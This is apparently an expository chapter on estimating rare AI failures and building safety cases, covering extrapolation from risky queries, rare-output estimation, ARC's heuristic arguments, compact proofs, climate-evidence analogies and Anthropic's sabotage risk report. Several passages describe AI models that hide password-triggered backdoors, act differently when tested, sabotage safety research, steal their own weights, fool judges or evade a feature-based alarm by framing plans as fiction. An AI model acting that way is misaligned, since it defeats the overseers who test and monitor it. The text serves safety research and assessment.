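A test that records only whether an answer was harmful doesn't show how likely a harmful answer was. The same request can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested for. They measure this probability for each test query and use the results to forecast the highest one among a much larger number of queries.

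Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It gives a rough idea of the worst query to expect among n. The forecast assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ c n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who asked each of the thousand test queries once would probably have seen no failure.

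Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract instructions for making it. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the network. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

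The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

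A single answer can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which any answer containing a key ingredient counted. They had to sample each query at least 100 times, which takes a lot of compute. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that set up a model as, say, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The method worked there too, although multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it is free to act.

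The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and that the riskiest queries in each group fail for the same reasons. If a rare trigger phrase is missing from the sample, the ten riskiest queries show no sign of the danger. The result is a forecast rather than an upper bound, so a safety case that used it would have to allow for the roughly one-third of forecasts that are too low.

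### Estimating rare outputs from a network's internals

If a failure is too rare to find by sampling, the network's internals may still show how close it comes to failing. Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers. They chose an output token (a word or word fragment) and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely to come next on random inputs of a given kind, such as strings of English words or scraps of code. They had run each model about four billion times, so they knew the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods they tested were limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

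One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search's bias toward them. If an input x has probability p(x) naturally and q(x) in the search, each sampled input that produces the output gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). For example, an input that occurs once in a billion naturally but once in a thousand in the search gets a weight of one millionth. The estimate is right on average, but it is zero if the search finds no inputs that produce the output.

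The other approach, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the rare output. In the better version, they recorded the network's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each one into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method relies on the two parts being independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

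Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for inputs that cause a rare output is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate how often each code appears by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaved only when its input contained a secret password, finding an input that triggers the misbehavior would be just as hard.

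Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize Wu and Hilton for adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They propose a score that doesn't require this adjustment and a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. The method keeps the activations closest to producing the target output, generates similar ones and repeats. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight stages that each have a one-in-ten chance.

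The new method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are usually preferable in a safety case. But the researchers observed the tendency to overestimate on tokens whose true probability they knew, and it doesn't guarantee that estimates for other behaviours will be too high.

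### Heuristic arguments

Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have since tried to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million runs.

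ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike in a proof, one may assume that two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. If that assumption is wrong in the example because a single cause produces all three conditions, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made the idea work for networks that consist only of MLP layers with random weights. They describe the inputs as a bell curve and calculate how each layer changes that distribution. At each layer they track quantities called cumulants, which describe the average activations, how pairs of neurons vary together and, in the more accurate versions, relationships among three or four neurons.

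With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers the factor was 10 to 100, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network. By the 3/n rule, 5,695 tests without a failure would only show that the probability was below about one in 1,900.

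ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that trained networks are harder because training can make particular relationships among many neurons important, and the method would discard them. ARC hopes to supply the missing information as "advice" that a program builds up during training. The advice might be as long as the network and as hard to read, since ARC wants an explanation that an algorithm can use, whether or not a person can follow it. ARC conjectures that, with good enough advice, such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling.

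If that works, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during this training, which could otherwise lower the estimate without making the model safer.

### Compact proofs

A proof does not assume that unrelated things will stay unrelated. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of very small transformers. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

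Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove that figure without any understanding of how the model works. This wouldn't work for a real language model, because even with inputs of just four tokens, the vocabulary of the transformers that Wu and Hilton used allows about 5 × 10¹⁸ of them. Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about how the models worked to get shorter proofs. A model attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attended to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

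A proof built on this account has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, which the researchers carry out for a particular model. For example, because the order of the numbers in an input hardly matters, they can assume the worst about the order and check a much smaller set of inputs, each with at most three different numbers. The theorem holds for any weights, so they only have to repeat the calculation for another model of the same design.

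The table shows four of the proofs. "Unexplained dimensions" measures how much of the model's behaviour the proof has to treat as unknown.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the model's three paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
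| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

These proofs offer a way to measure understanding. Checking every input gives a complete guarantee but takes an enormous amount of calculation, while a proof of no length gives no guarantee. An explanation allows a better guarantee for the same amount of calculation, or the same guarantee for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging how accurate and simple explanations are, however researchers found them, and cites two later papers that use it. Inputs that an average faithfulness score would hide weaken a proof's guarantee unless the proof can rule out failures on them.

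The measure is imperfect, as the last two rows of the table show. Dropping one refinement halved the guarantee, although the proof left about as much of the model unexplained as before. A weak guarantee may therefore come from a crude proof rather than a poor explanation.

### What the unexplained remainder costs

A proof has to hold even if whatever an explanation leaves out does as much harm as it can. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points, and 100 unexplained parts of the network each add 0.2 points to that lead or subtract 0.2 from it. If their signs are random, their combined effect is typically about 2 points, and the correct answer wins easily. But if all 100 subtract, the lead falls by 20 points and the rival wins. Without information about how the parts combine, a proof can't rule out that case, so it can't guarantee the correct answer.

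A heuristic argument could treat the signs as independent. At least 75 of the 100 would have to push the wrong way to wipe out the lead, and the chance of that would be about one in 3.5 million. This estimate is useful if the signs are independent, but badly wrong if some rare input makes them all push the wrong way. The proof doesn't rule out such an input, so it gives no guarantee.

Gross and colleagues met this problem even in a one-layer model. In one proof, they replaced two parts of the model with simple approximations. The proof guaranteed 61% accuracy when they carefully limited the errors this introduced, but only 0.0003% when they used a cruder limit. They call these errors "structureless" and consider them a key obstacle to larger proofs, because the worst case grows quickly as errors pass from one part to the next, even when each error is small in practice.

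The unexplained part of a large language model therefore matters more than its size suggests. An explanation of 95% of a behaviour may be very informative about typical cases, but a proof based on it could still be worthless.

### How far the methods reach

Of these methods, only extrapolating from risky queries has worked on commercial models, and only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the same curve could extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require running that many.

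Explanations good enough to replace sampling have been found only for much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes tiny networks that ARC trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, the researchers calculated from the weights alone that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. After substantial work on one with 432, they identified what several of its neurons do but couldn't use that to estimate its accuracy well. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling on that network a major breakthrough.

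The networks Gross and colleagues studied were larger, but ARC sets a stricter standard. It counts a network as fully understood only when almost nothing about its accuracy is a coincidence. The best of the short proofs guaranteed 95.3% accuracy for networks that were right 99.92% of the time. As a safety bound, that guarantee would allow 47,000 failures in a million uses, when the true number was about 800.

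Depth remains a problem even for random networks. In 2026, ARC launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes to improve its estimates for these networks. One participant, jamesrahenry, reports that careful sampling was still the best method in the first phase.

Estimates from internals and proofs also need exact definitions of the inputs and of what counts as a failure. These are easy to give for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write down the distribution of next month's requests to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could define a failure, for instance by judging whether code contains a bug. The estimate would then have to cover the judge too, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its judge could learn to fool it.

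A developer can avoid part of the problem by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer the service can run at low risk. One day's real queries are more likely than a test set to resemble the next day's, though an attacker can still try something new.

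## Combining incomplete evidence and matching it to the stakes

Tests, diagnoses, proofs and patterns across models each leave much unknown, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to combine them. Climate scientists have done this most carefully for climate sensitivity. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have more experience deciding how much evidence to demand when mistakes can range from harmless to fatal.

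### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, narrowed it by combining three lines of evidence:

- *Processes.* They estimated each feedback separately, such as the one from low clouds, using satellite observations, detailed cloud simulations and climate models.
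- *The historical record.* They compared the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing that caused it.
- *The distant past.* They used mainly the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

No single line of evidence was enough. The historical record is weak evidence against a high climate sensitivity, because the recent pattern of sea temperatures may have held warming back. Even combined, the evidence from climate processes and the historical record left a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.4 °C. Evidence from the distant past pointed to values around 2.5 °C but was consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 5 °C.

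All three lines provide information about the feedback parameter λ, which is negative here, as in the earlier formula for twentieth-century warming. Climate sensitivity is −F/λ, where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. The process evidence alone gave a best estimate for λ of −1.3, and so a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. Sherwood and colleagues combined the lines using Bayes' rule, approximately as follows:

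p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(historical record | λ) × p(distant past | λ)

The first term is the probability of each value of λ given the process evidence and a starting assumption, called a prior. The other two are likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed warming, or the observed ice-age cooling, would be if λ had a given value. The researchers multiplied the three terms for every value of λ and rescaled the results so that they added up to 1. A value gets a high probability only if it fits all three lines of evidence reasonably well. For example, if one line showed that sensitivity was above 3 °C and another that it was between 0 and 4 °C, together they would put it between 3 and 4 °C.

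The resulting 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and the 90% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The range narrowed mostly at the low end. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C was 7% in the main calculation and as high as 18% in alternatives the researchers considered plausible.

They also described what would have to be wrong for sensitivity to be 1.5 °C or less. Clouds would have to dampen warming, contrary to the satellite evidence. Aerosols would have to have had almost no cooling effect, or the oceans would have to warm much less evenly than expected. Temperature changes in the distant past would also have to be smaller than the physical traces indicate, or feedbacks would have to vary more with climate than expected. An AI developer could organise a safety case the same way, by listing everything that would have to be wrong for the system to be dangerous despite the evidence.

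### Errors that lines of evidence share

Multiplying the terms is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent. Sherwood and colleagues explain this with thermometers. If two thermometers of different designs each have a typical error of 2 °C, combining their readings reduces the error to about 1.4 °C. Reading one thermometer twice doesn't reduce its error. If the two thermometers come from the same manufacturer, someone has to find out what causes their errors to know how much combining the readings helps.

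The researchers had used climate models to interpret all three lines of evidence, so errors in the models could have affected all three. For this reason, they did not count the models' own sensitivities as evidence. They also left emergent constraints out of the main calculation, partly because these might overlap with the other evidence. Adding them moved the range up by only 0.1 °C.

Some shared errors would cancel. If climate models exaggerate how clouds respond to the pattern of sea temperatures, the historical estimate of sensitivity is too high but the estimate from the distant past may be too low. The researchers were more concerned about an error that would bias two estimates in the same direction. The recent pattern of warming, which models failed to predict, might be partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, in which case both the process and historical estimates would be too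 high.

To test how much this mattered, they did a simplified calculation with bell curves. They treated the process estimate of λ as −1.30 ± 0.44 and the historical estimate as −1.07 ± 0.55, and assumed that both contained the same error with a standard deviation of c = 0.21. This left separate errors of a = 0.39 and b = 0.51. The variance of the combined estimate is then

1 / (1/a² + 1/b²) + c²

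Combining the two lines of evidence partly averages out their separate errors but does not reduce the error they share. The combined standard deviation is 0.37, compared with 0.34 if the lines were independent. In this simplified calculation, the 90% range for climate sensitivity widens from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The effect is small because the assumed shared error is small, and the researchers had to choose its size by judgement.

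They could not test for shared errors that nobody had thought of, so they also repeated the calculation leaving out one line of evidence at a time. The table includes a version with a prior that treats all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally probable, rather than all values of λ as in the main calculation.

| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
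| Without processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the distant past | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three lines, different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

The lower limits barely change, so they don't depend much on any one line of evidence. The upper limits are less secure, because changing the prior raises the top of the 90% range by 1 °C even with the same evidence.

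### When lines of evidence disagree

Two members of the team, Marvel and Webb (2025), later described a weakness of multiplying likelihoods in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. In what they call the "Twin Peaks" problem, the combined estimate can look precise because the lines of evidence barely overlap. Suppose one line puts sensitivity at 2 ± 0.5 °C and another at 5 ± 0.5 °C. With bell curves, the combined estimate is 3.5 ± 0.35 °C, a value that each line alone makes very unlikely. The combined range is narrower than either original range, although a sensible person would become less certain after seeing such a conflict.

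Marvel and Webb suggest asking whether the two lines of evidence measure the same thing, since feedbacks in an ice age may differ from those in a warmer world. When they allowed for this, the model explained the historical and ice-age evidence 1.33 times as well as before. With a different reconstruction of the ice age, it explained the evidence 0.93 times as well, slightly worse than before. The choice of reconstruction also had a large effect by itself. A simple calculation from ice-age evidence alone gave a 90% range for climate sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 °C with the figures Sherwood's team had used and 2.6 to 4.7 °C with the other reconstruction.

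Experts can't avoid such choices, so Marvel and Webb recommend making them visible. The organisers of an assessment would specify in advance how to interpret the evidence, and each expert would state a prior. In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warn that common rules of thumb for combining evidence easily mislead people. They use explicit networks of probabilities instead.

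An explicit calculation is also easier to correct. Sherwood's team had not allowed for the pattern of sea temperatures specific to the ice age. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* added that correction, reran the published code and obtained lower estimates. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* updated one cloud feedback and left the rest unchanged.

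AI developers may face similar conflicts. If a probe of a model's internals indicates deception but the model behaves honestly in every test, averaging the two results would hide the disagreement. The developer should first find out whether the probe responds to deception or to something else, such as fiction about liars.

### Climate models that ran too hot

As the combined evidence narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity, the range across models widened. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. The IPCC had usually weighted all models equally, a practice known as model democracy. Doing so with CMIP6 would have produced projections warmer than the rest of the evidence supported.

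For its Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, the IPCC instead produced "assessed" projections of global temperature. It averaged the results of three published methods that weight models by how well they match observed warming. It then combined this average with the output of an emulator, a much simpler model set to the assessed climate sensitivity. It released the data and instructions so that others could reproduce the projections. Depending on emissions, the assessed warming in 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain CMIP6 average.

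RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, objected to the claim that CMIP6 "runs hot", because only some of the models do. It also pointed out that the plain average across models means little, because it depends on which centres happened to submit them.

The assessed projections cover only global averages, so they don't help someone plan for drought in one region. A guest article in Carbon Brief suggests two solutions. Researchers can leave out models whose transient climate response is outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This response is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Leaving out these models closely reproduces the assessed projections but discards 40% of the models. Alternatively, researchers can keep every model and compare them at the same amount of global warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reaches it. A model that warms too fast may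 still simulate drought well in a world 2 °C warmer.

The guest authors would also keep the hot models for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes. This applies Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose, since a model that is unsuitable for a best estimate can still be useful for studying a worst case. But once researchers have selected models for agreeing with the assessed sensitivity, they can't cite that agreement as further evidence for it.

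### How the IPCC expresses confidence

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales that IPCC authors use to describe uncertainty. The likelihood scale gives probabilities, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. On the confidence scale, which runs from very low to very high, authors judge the basis for a finding by the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and by how far different sources agree.

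The two scales let the IPCC report a number separately from the strength of its support. Its 2021 report gave a very likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 °C (high confidence) to 5 °C (medium confidence). Confidence in the upper limit was lower largely because, as Marvel and Webb explain, not every line of evidence supported it. This was more cautious than reading both limits from a single combined curve. The caution seems justified in hindsight, because Armour and colleagues later found that recent warming provides very little information about climate sensitivity.

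The wording helps only if authors use it consistently. Janzwood (2020) notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently.

An AI developer could use the same format. For example, a safety case might put the rate of harmful answers below one in 10,000 for ordinary customers (high confidence) and below one in 100 for determined attackers (low confidence). A reader would then know which claim needed more work.

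### Three checks on the same AI model

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A developer runs three checks: a set of behavioural tests, an audit of the model's internals and a review of its training data. Each check misses a flaw 20% of the time, and none of them raises false alarms. If m is the chance that a flaw evades every check, the chance that a model has a flaw after passing them all is

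0.10m / (0.10m + 0.90)

If the misses are independent, m is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the remaining chance of a flaw is about 0.09%.

Now suppose that one flaw in ten evades all three checks together, and that the checks independently miss 20% of the others. Then m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107, and the remaining chance is about 1.2%. That is 13 times as high, although the developer has seen exactly the same results. (Each check now misses 28% of flaws overall. Keeping that figure at 20% would still leave a chance of about 1.1%.)

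| Checks passed | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance if one flaw in ten evades every check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |

If the checks share a blind spot, the fourth and fifth add almost no assurance. The developer would do better to look for a check that fails for a different reason.

Different checks on an AI model may plausibly share blind spots. A flaw that appears only when the input contains a secret password could escape both behavioural tests and an audit of the model's internals, if the auditors only study the network while it processes ordinary text. Checks could also share blind spots if developers refined them all on the same planted flaws.

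Developers could estimate how much the checks' misses overlap by running all three checks on a set of planted flaws and counting the flaws that all three miss. With 50 planted flaws, they should expect fewer than one such flaw if the misses are independent, and about five if all three checks miss one flaw in ten. An experiment of that size would usually distinguish the two possibilities, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

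### Matching the evidence to the risk

Whether a 1.2% chance of a flaw is acceptable depends on what the flaw could do. Engineers who use computer models to evaluate medical devices have a standard for such decisions, V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. They begin by stating the question they want to answer and the model's context of use, meaning its exact role in answering that question. They then rate the risk of relying on the model from two factors:

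- *Model influence* is how much weight the model has in the decision compared with other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how much harm could result from a wrong decision.

The higher the risk, the more demanding the goals are for checking the code, comparing the model with experiments and ensuring those experiments resemble the intended use. For example, a company might simulate metal fatigue in a heart stent to choose which designs to test in the laboratory. The simulation then has little influence on whether an unsafe stent reaches patients. If the company wanted to skip the laboratory tests, the same simulation would need much stronger support.

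In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar approach for AI models that companies use to support regulatory decisions about drugs. In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is used to determine which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being monitored in hospital. The FDA rates the risk as high because the model is the only basis for the decision and an error could kill someone. In another example, an AI model checks how full vials are on a production line, but it has less influence because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently.

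Under the FDA's draft, a company whose model isn't credible enough for its use can collect more evidence about the model, add other evidence to the decision, introduce safeguards, change the model or give up that use. A developer who can't explain a network any better may therefore still be able to make it acceptable by giving it less influence over the decision.

The office that uses a language model to draft letters has a clerk read each one, which reduces the model's influence only if the clerk catches the model's errors. A clerk who trusts fluent writing may miss the same plausible mistakes that the model did, so this safeguard also depends on the clerk's judgment being independent of the model's. An AI agent that acts without review has the most influence a model can have, and only its permissions limit the consequences.

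Both frameworks help people decide which uses deserve the most scrutiny, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough.

### Drugs approved without a known mechanism

People who think that good trials can replace understanding usually cite medicine. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, but not to explain how a drug works. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still debate how it works. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London cited lithium and aspirin in arguing that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it.

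Trials can also expose a bad explanation. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. This reasoning persuaded many cardiologists. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, encainide and flecainide did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Doctors acting on a partial understanding of the mechanism had given patients drugs that more than doubled their risk of death.

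This is a strong argument for running trials, but it supports replacing understanding with trials only if later patients resemble those in the trial, the drug stays the same, and its harms are common enough and appear soon enough for the trial to detect them. A trial of 3,000 people with no case of a side effect shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, so regulators continue to collect reports after approval. They can safely rely on these reports because most side effects harm patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug.

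An AI system that looks for fractures in X-rays can meet these conditions if the hospital uses similar scanners and the developer doesn't change the model. A general-purpose agent meets few of them. Customers give it new kinds of work, developers update it often, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. If the feared harm is a single irreversible event, nobody can wait for reports of the first cases before acting.

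Drug regulators don't rely on trials alone either. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it normally has to know the drug's chemical composition and test its toxicity in animals. This partial understanding of what the drug might do helps protect the first volunteers, who take it before there are any results from human trials.

### Trusting a reliable method

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accepted Humphreys's claim that computer simulations are essentially opaque, but argued that people can still be justified in believing the results. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The person does not have to follow the calculation, just as most people can trust their eyesight without knowing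 how vision works.

People still need reasons to think a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, which test the code and compare its output with the world; robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result; the history of successes and failures with similar simulations; and expert knowledge. Their argument fits climate science well, because scientists trust climate models for some purposes even though they can't follow a single run.

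One reply is that using these sources already requires a good deal of understanding. Experts need to know something about how models work to judge whether two of them are different enough for their agreement to count as evidence, or whether a past success is relevant to a new problem. Durán and Formanek can accept this, since they deny only that people need to understand everything. But their argument then gives less support to trusting a system that people understand only through its test scores.

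A second reply comes from an older debate about reliabilism. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that any process belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and that reliabilists need a principled way to choose among them. The AI weather models that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones illustrate the problem. They were about as reliable as the other models at forecasting global weather, but not reliable at all for Category 5 cyclones. To judge which description mattered for the next storm, a forecaster would have needed to know what was missing from the training data, which the models' record on ordinary weather could not reveal.

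## How AI safety cases have used evidence about internals

AI developers now publish arguments that particular models are safe enough to use. The argument in a 2024 proposal from Anthropic relied mainly on evidence about a network's internals. In reports on real models since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have used such evidence mainly to support other evidence or expose weaknesses in it.

### An alarm made of features

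In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy, meant for models with enough strategic ability to sabotage the work of people who rely on them. One of the sketches argues from mechanistic interpretability, in four steps:

1. **Find features of high concern.** Researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to look for features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. They examine which text activates each feature, and which features become active when someone instructs the model to misbehave or alters its activity so that it does.
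2. **Monitor them.** If these features activate more than a handful of times in use, inside or outside the company, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
3. **Look for a difference between tests and real use.** Researchers change the model's features to see whether its behaviour depends on believing that someone is testing it.
4. **Validate the method on deliberately misaligned models.** One team trains models to misbehave in a particular situation without setting off the alarm, and another team tries to catch them.

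Grosse offered this as a candidate argument rather than company policy, and said that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

The sketch requires only a detector that goes off when the model plans something terrible, not an explanation of the whole model. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, noted in 2024 that interpretability could support a safety case by either detecting misalignment or removing it. A developer who uses it for detection needs other evidence that the detector is accurate, for example from people who try to defeat it.

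The withdrawal rule makes that standard hard to meet. Suppose a service answers ten million requests a day, and the developer will tolerate five false alarms in 100 days. The features must activate by mistake on no more than five requests in a billion. The developer can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic because a computer does the checking, but missed sabotage is harder to measure. If the alarm catches 20 out of 20 deliberately misaligned models, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, and that figure applies only to models like those 20.

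Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, objected to the first step. Autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in the data researchers give them. But features of high concern must almost never occur in ordinary data, or the rule would force the developer to withdraw every model. The examples therefore have to come from somewhere else, and Goldowsky-Dill found a difficulty with each source:

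- Researchers could learn the features from the model before its safety training, but the features might change during that training.
- They could give the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, but reading about sabotage may not activate the same features as planning it.
- They could tell the model to misbehave, but a developer wants a model that refuses to do anything catastrophic even when told to.
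- They could push the model's activity towards bad behaviour, but it is unclear how to apply features learned from an altered model to the original.

In each case, the developer has to hope that the features carry over to real sabotage. Goldowsky-Dill thought evidence could make this seem likely but would rarely justify high confidence. The problem is easier for features that are worrying only in some contexts. For example, researchers might find a deception feature by having a model play a dishonest car salesman. The same feature might also activate when the model vouches for code it has sabotaged, though researchers would still have to test that.

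In reply, Grosse's side accepted that finding these features was an open problem. If developers cannot find single features that indicate bad intent reliably enough, they could use circuits or combinations of features instead. For example, the alarm might go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for fictional characters are not. This could reduce false alarms from stories about villains, but it would also let a model avoid the alarm by treating its plan as fiction.

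Another critic noticed that the sketch assumes sabotage can't happen unless a known feature activates. But a network may have several mechanisms for the same behaviour. Autoencoders also find different features each time researchers retrain them, so nobody can yet show that a list of dangerous features is complete.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented Anthropic's first full argument about the risks from a real model in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They assessed Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, and concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the existing risk without claiming to have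 met a fixed target.

The team had expected to make three largely independent arguments, as Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained in a talk. The model would be unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, it would not want to, and people would stop it if it tried. None of these turned out to be strong enough alone:

- *Ability.* Without monitoring, current models can already do a lot of harm through simple forms of sabotage.
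- *Intention.* Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign goals, but could not rule out that an unusual situation might occasionally knock a model out of its normal character.
- *Control.* No leading developer had all the monitoring it would need, partly because of privacy and slow response times.

The team instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that tampers with safety research or steals its own weights. They collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and its safeguards and used them to explain why each pathway posed a low risk. Sherwood and colleagues similarly listed what would have to be wrong for climate sensitivity to be very low. The team's approach has a similar weakness, since a pathway that nobody thought of gets no analysis. They kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident that ruling out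 those nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly.

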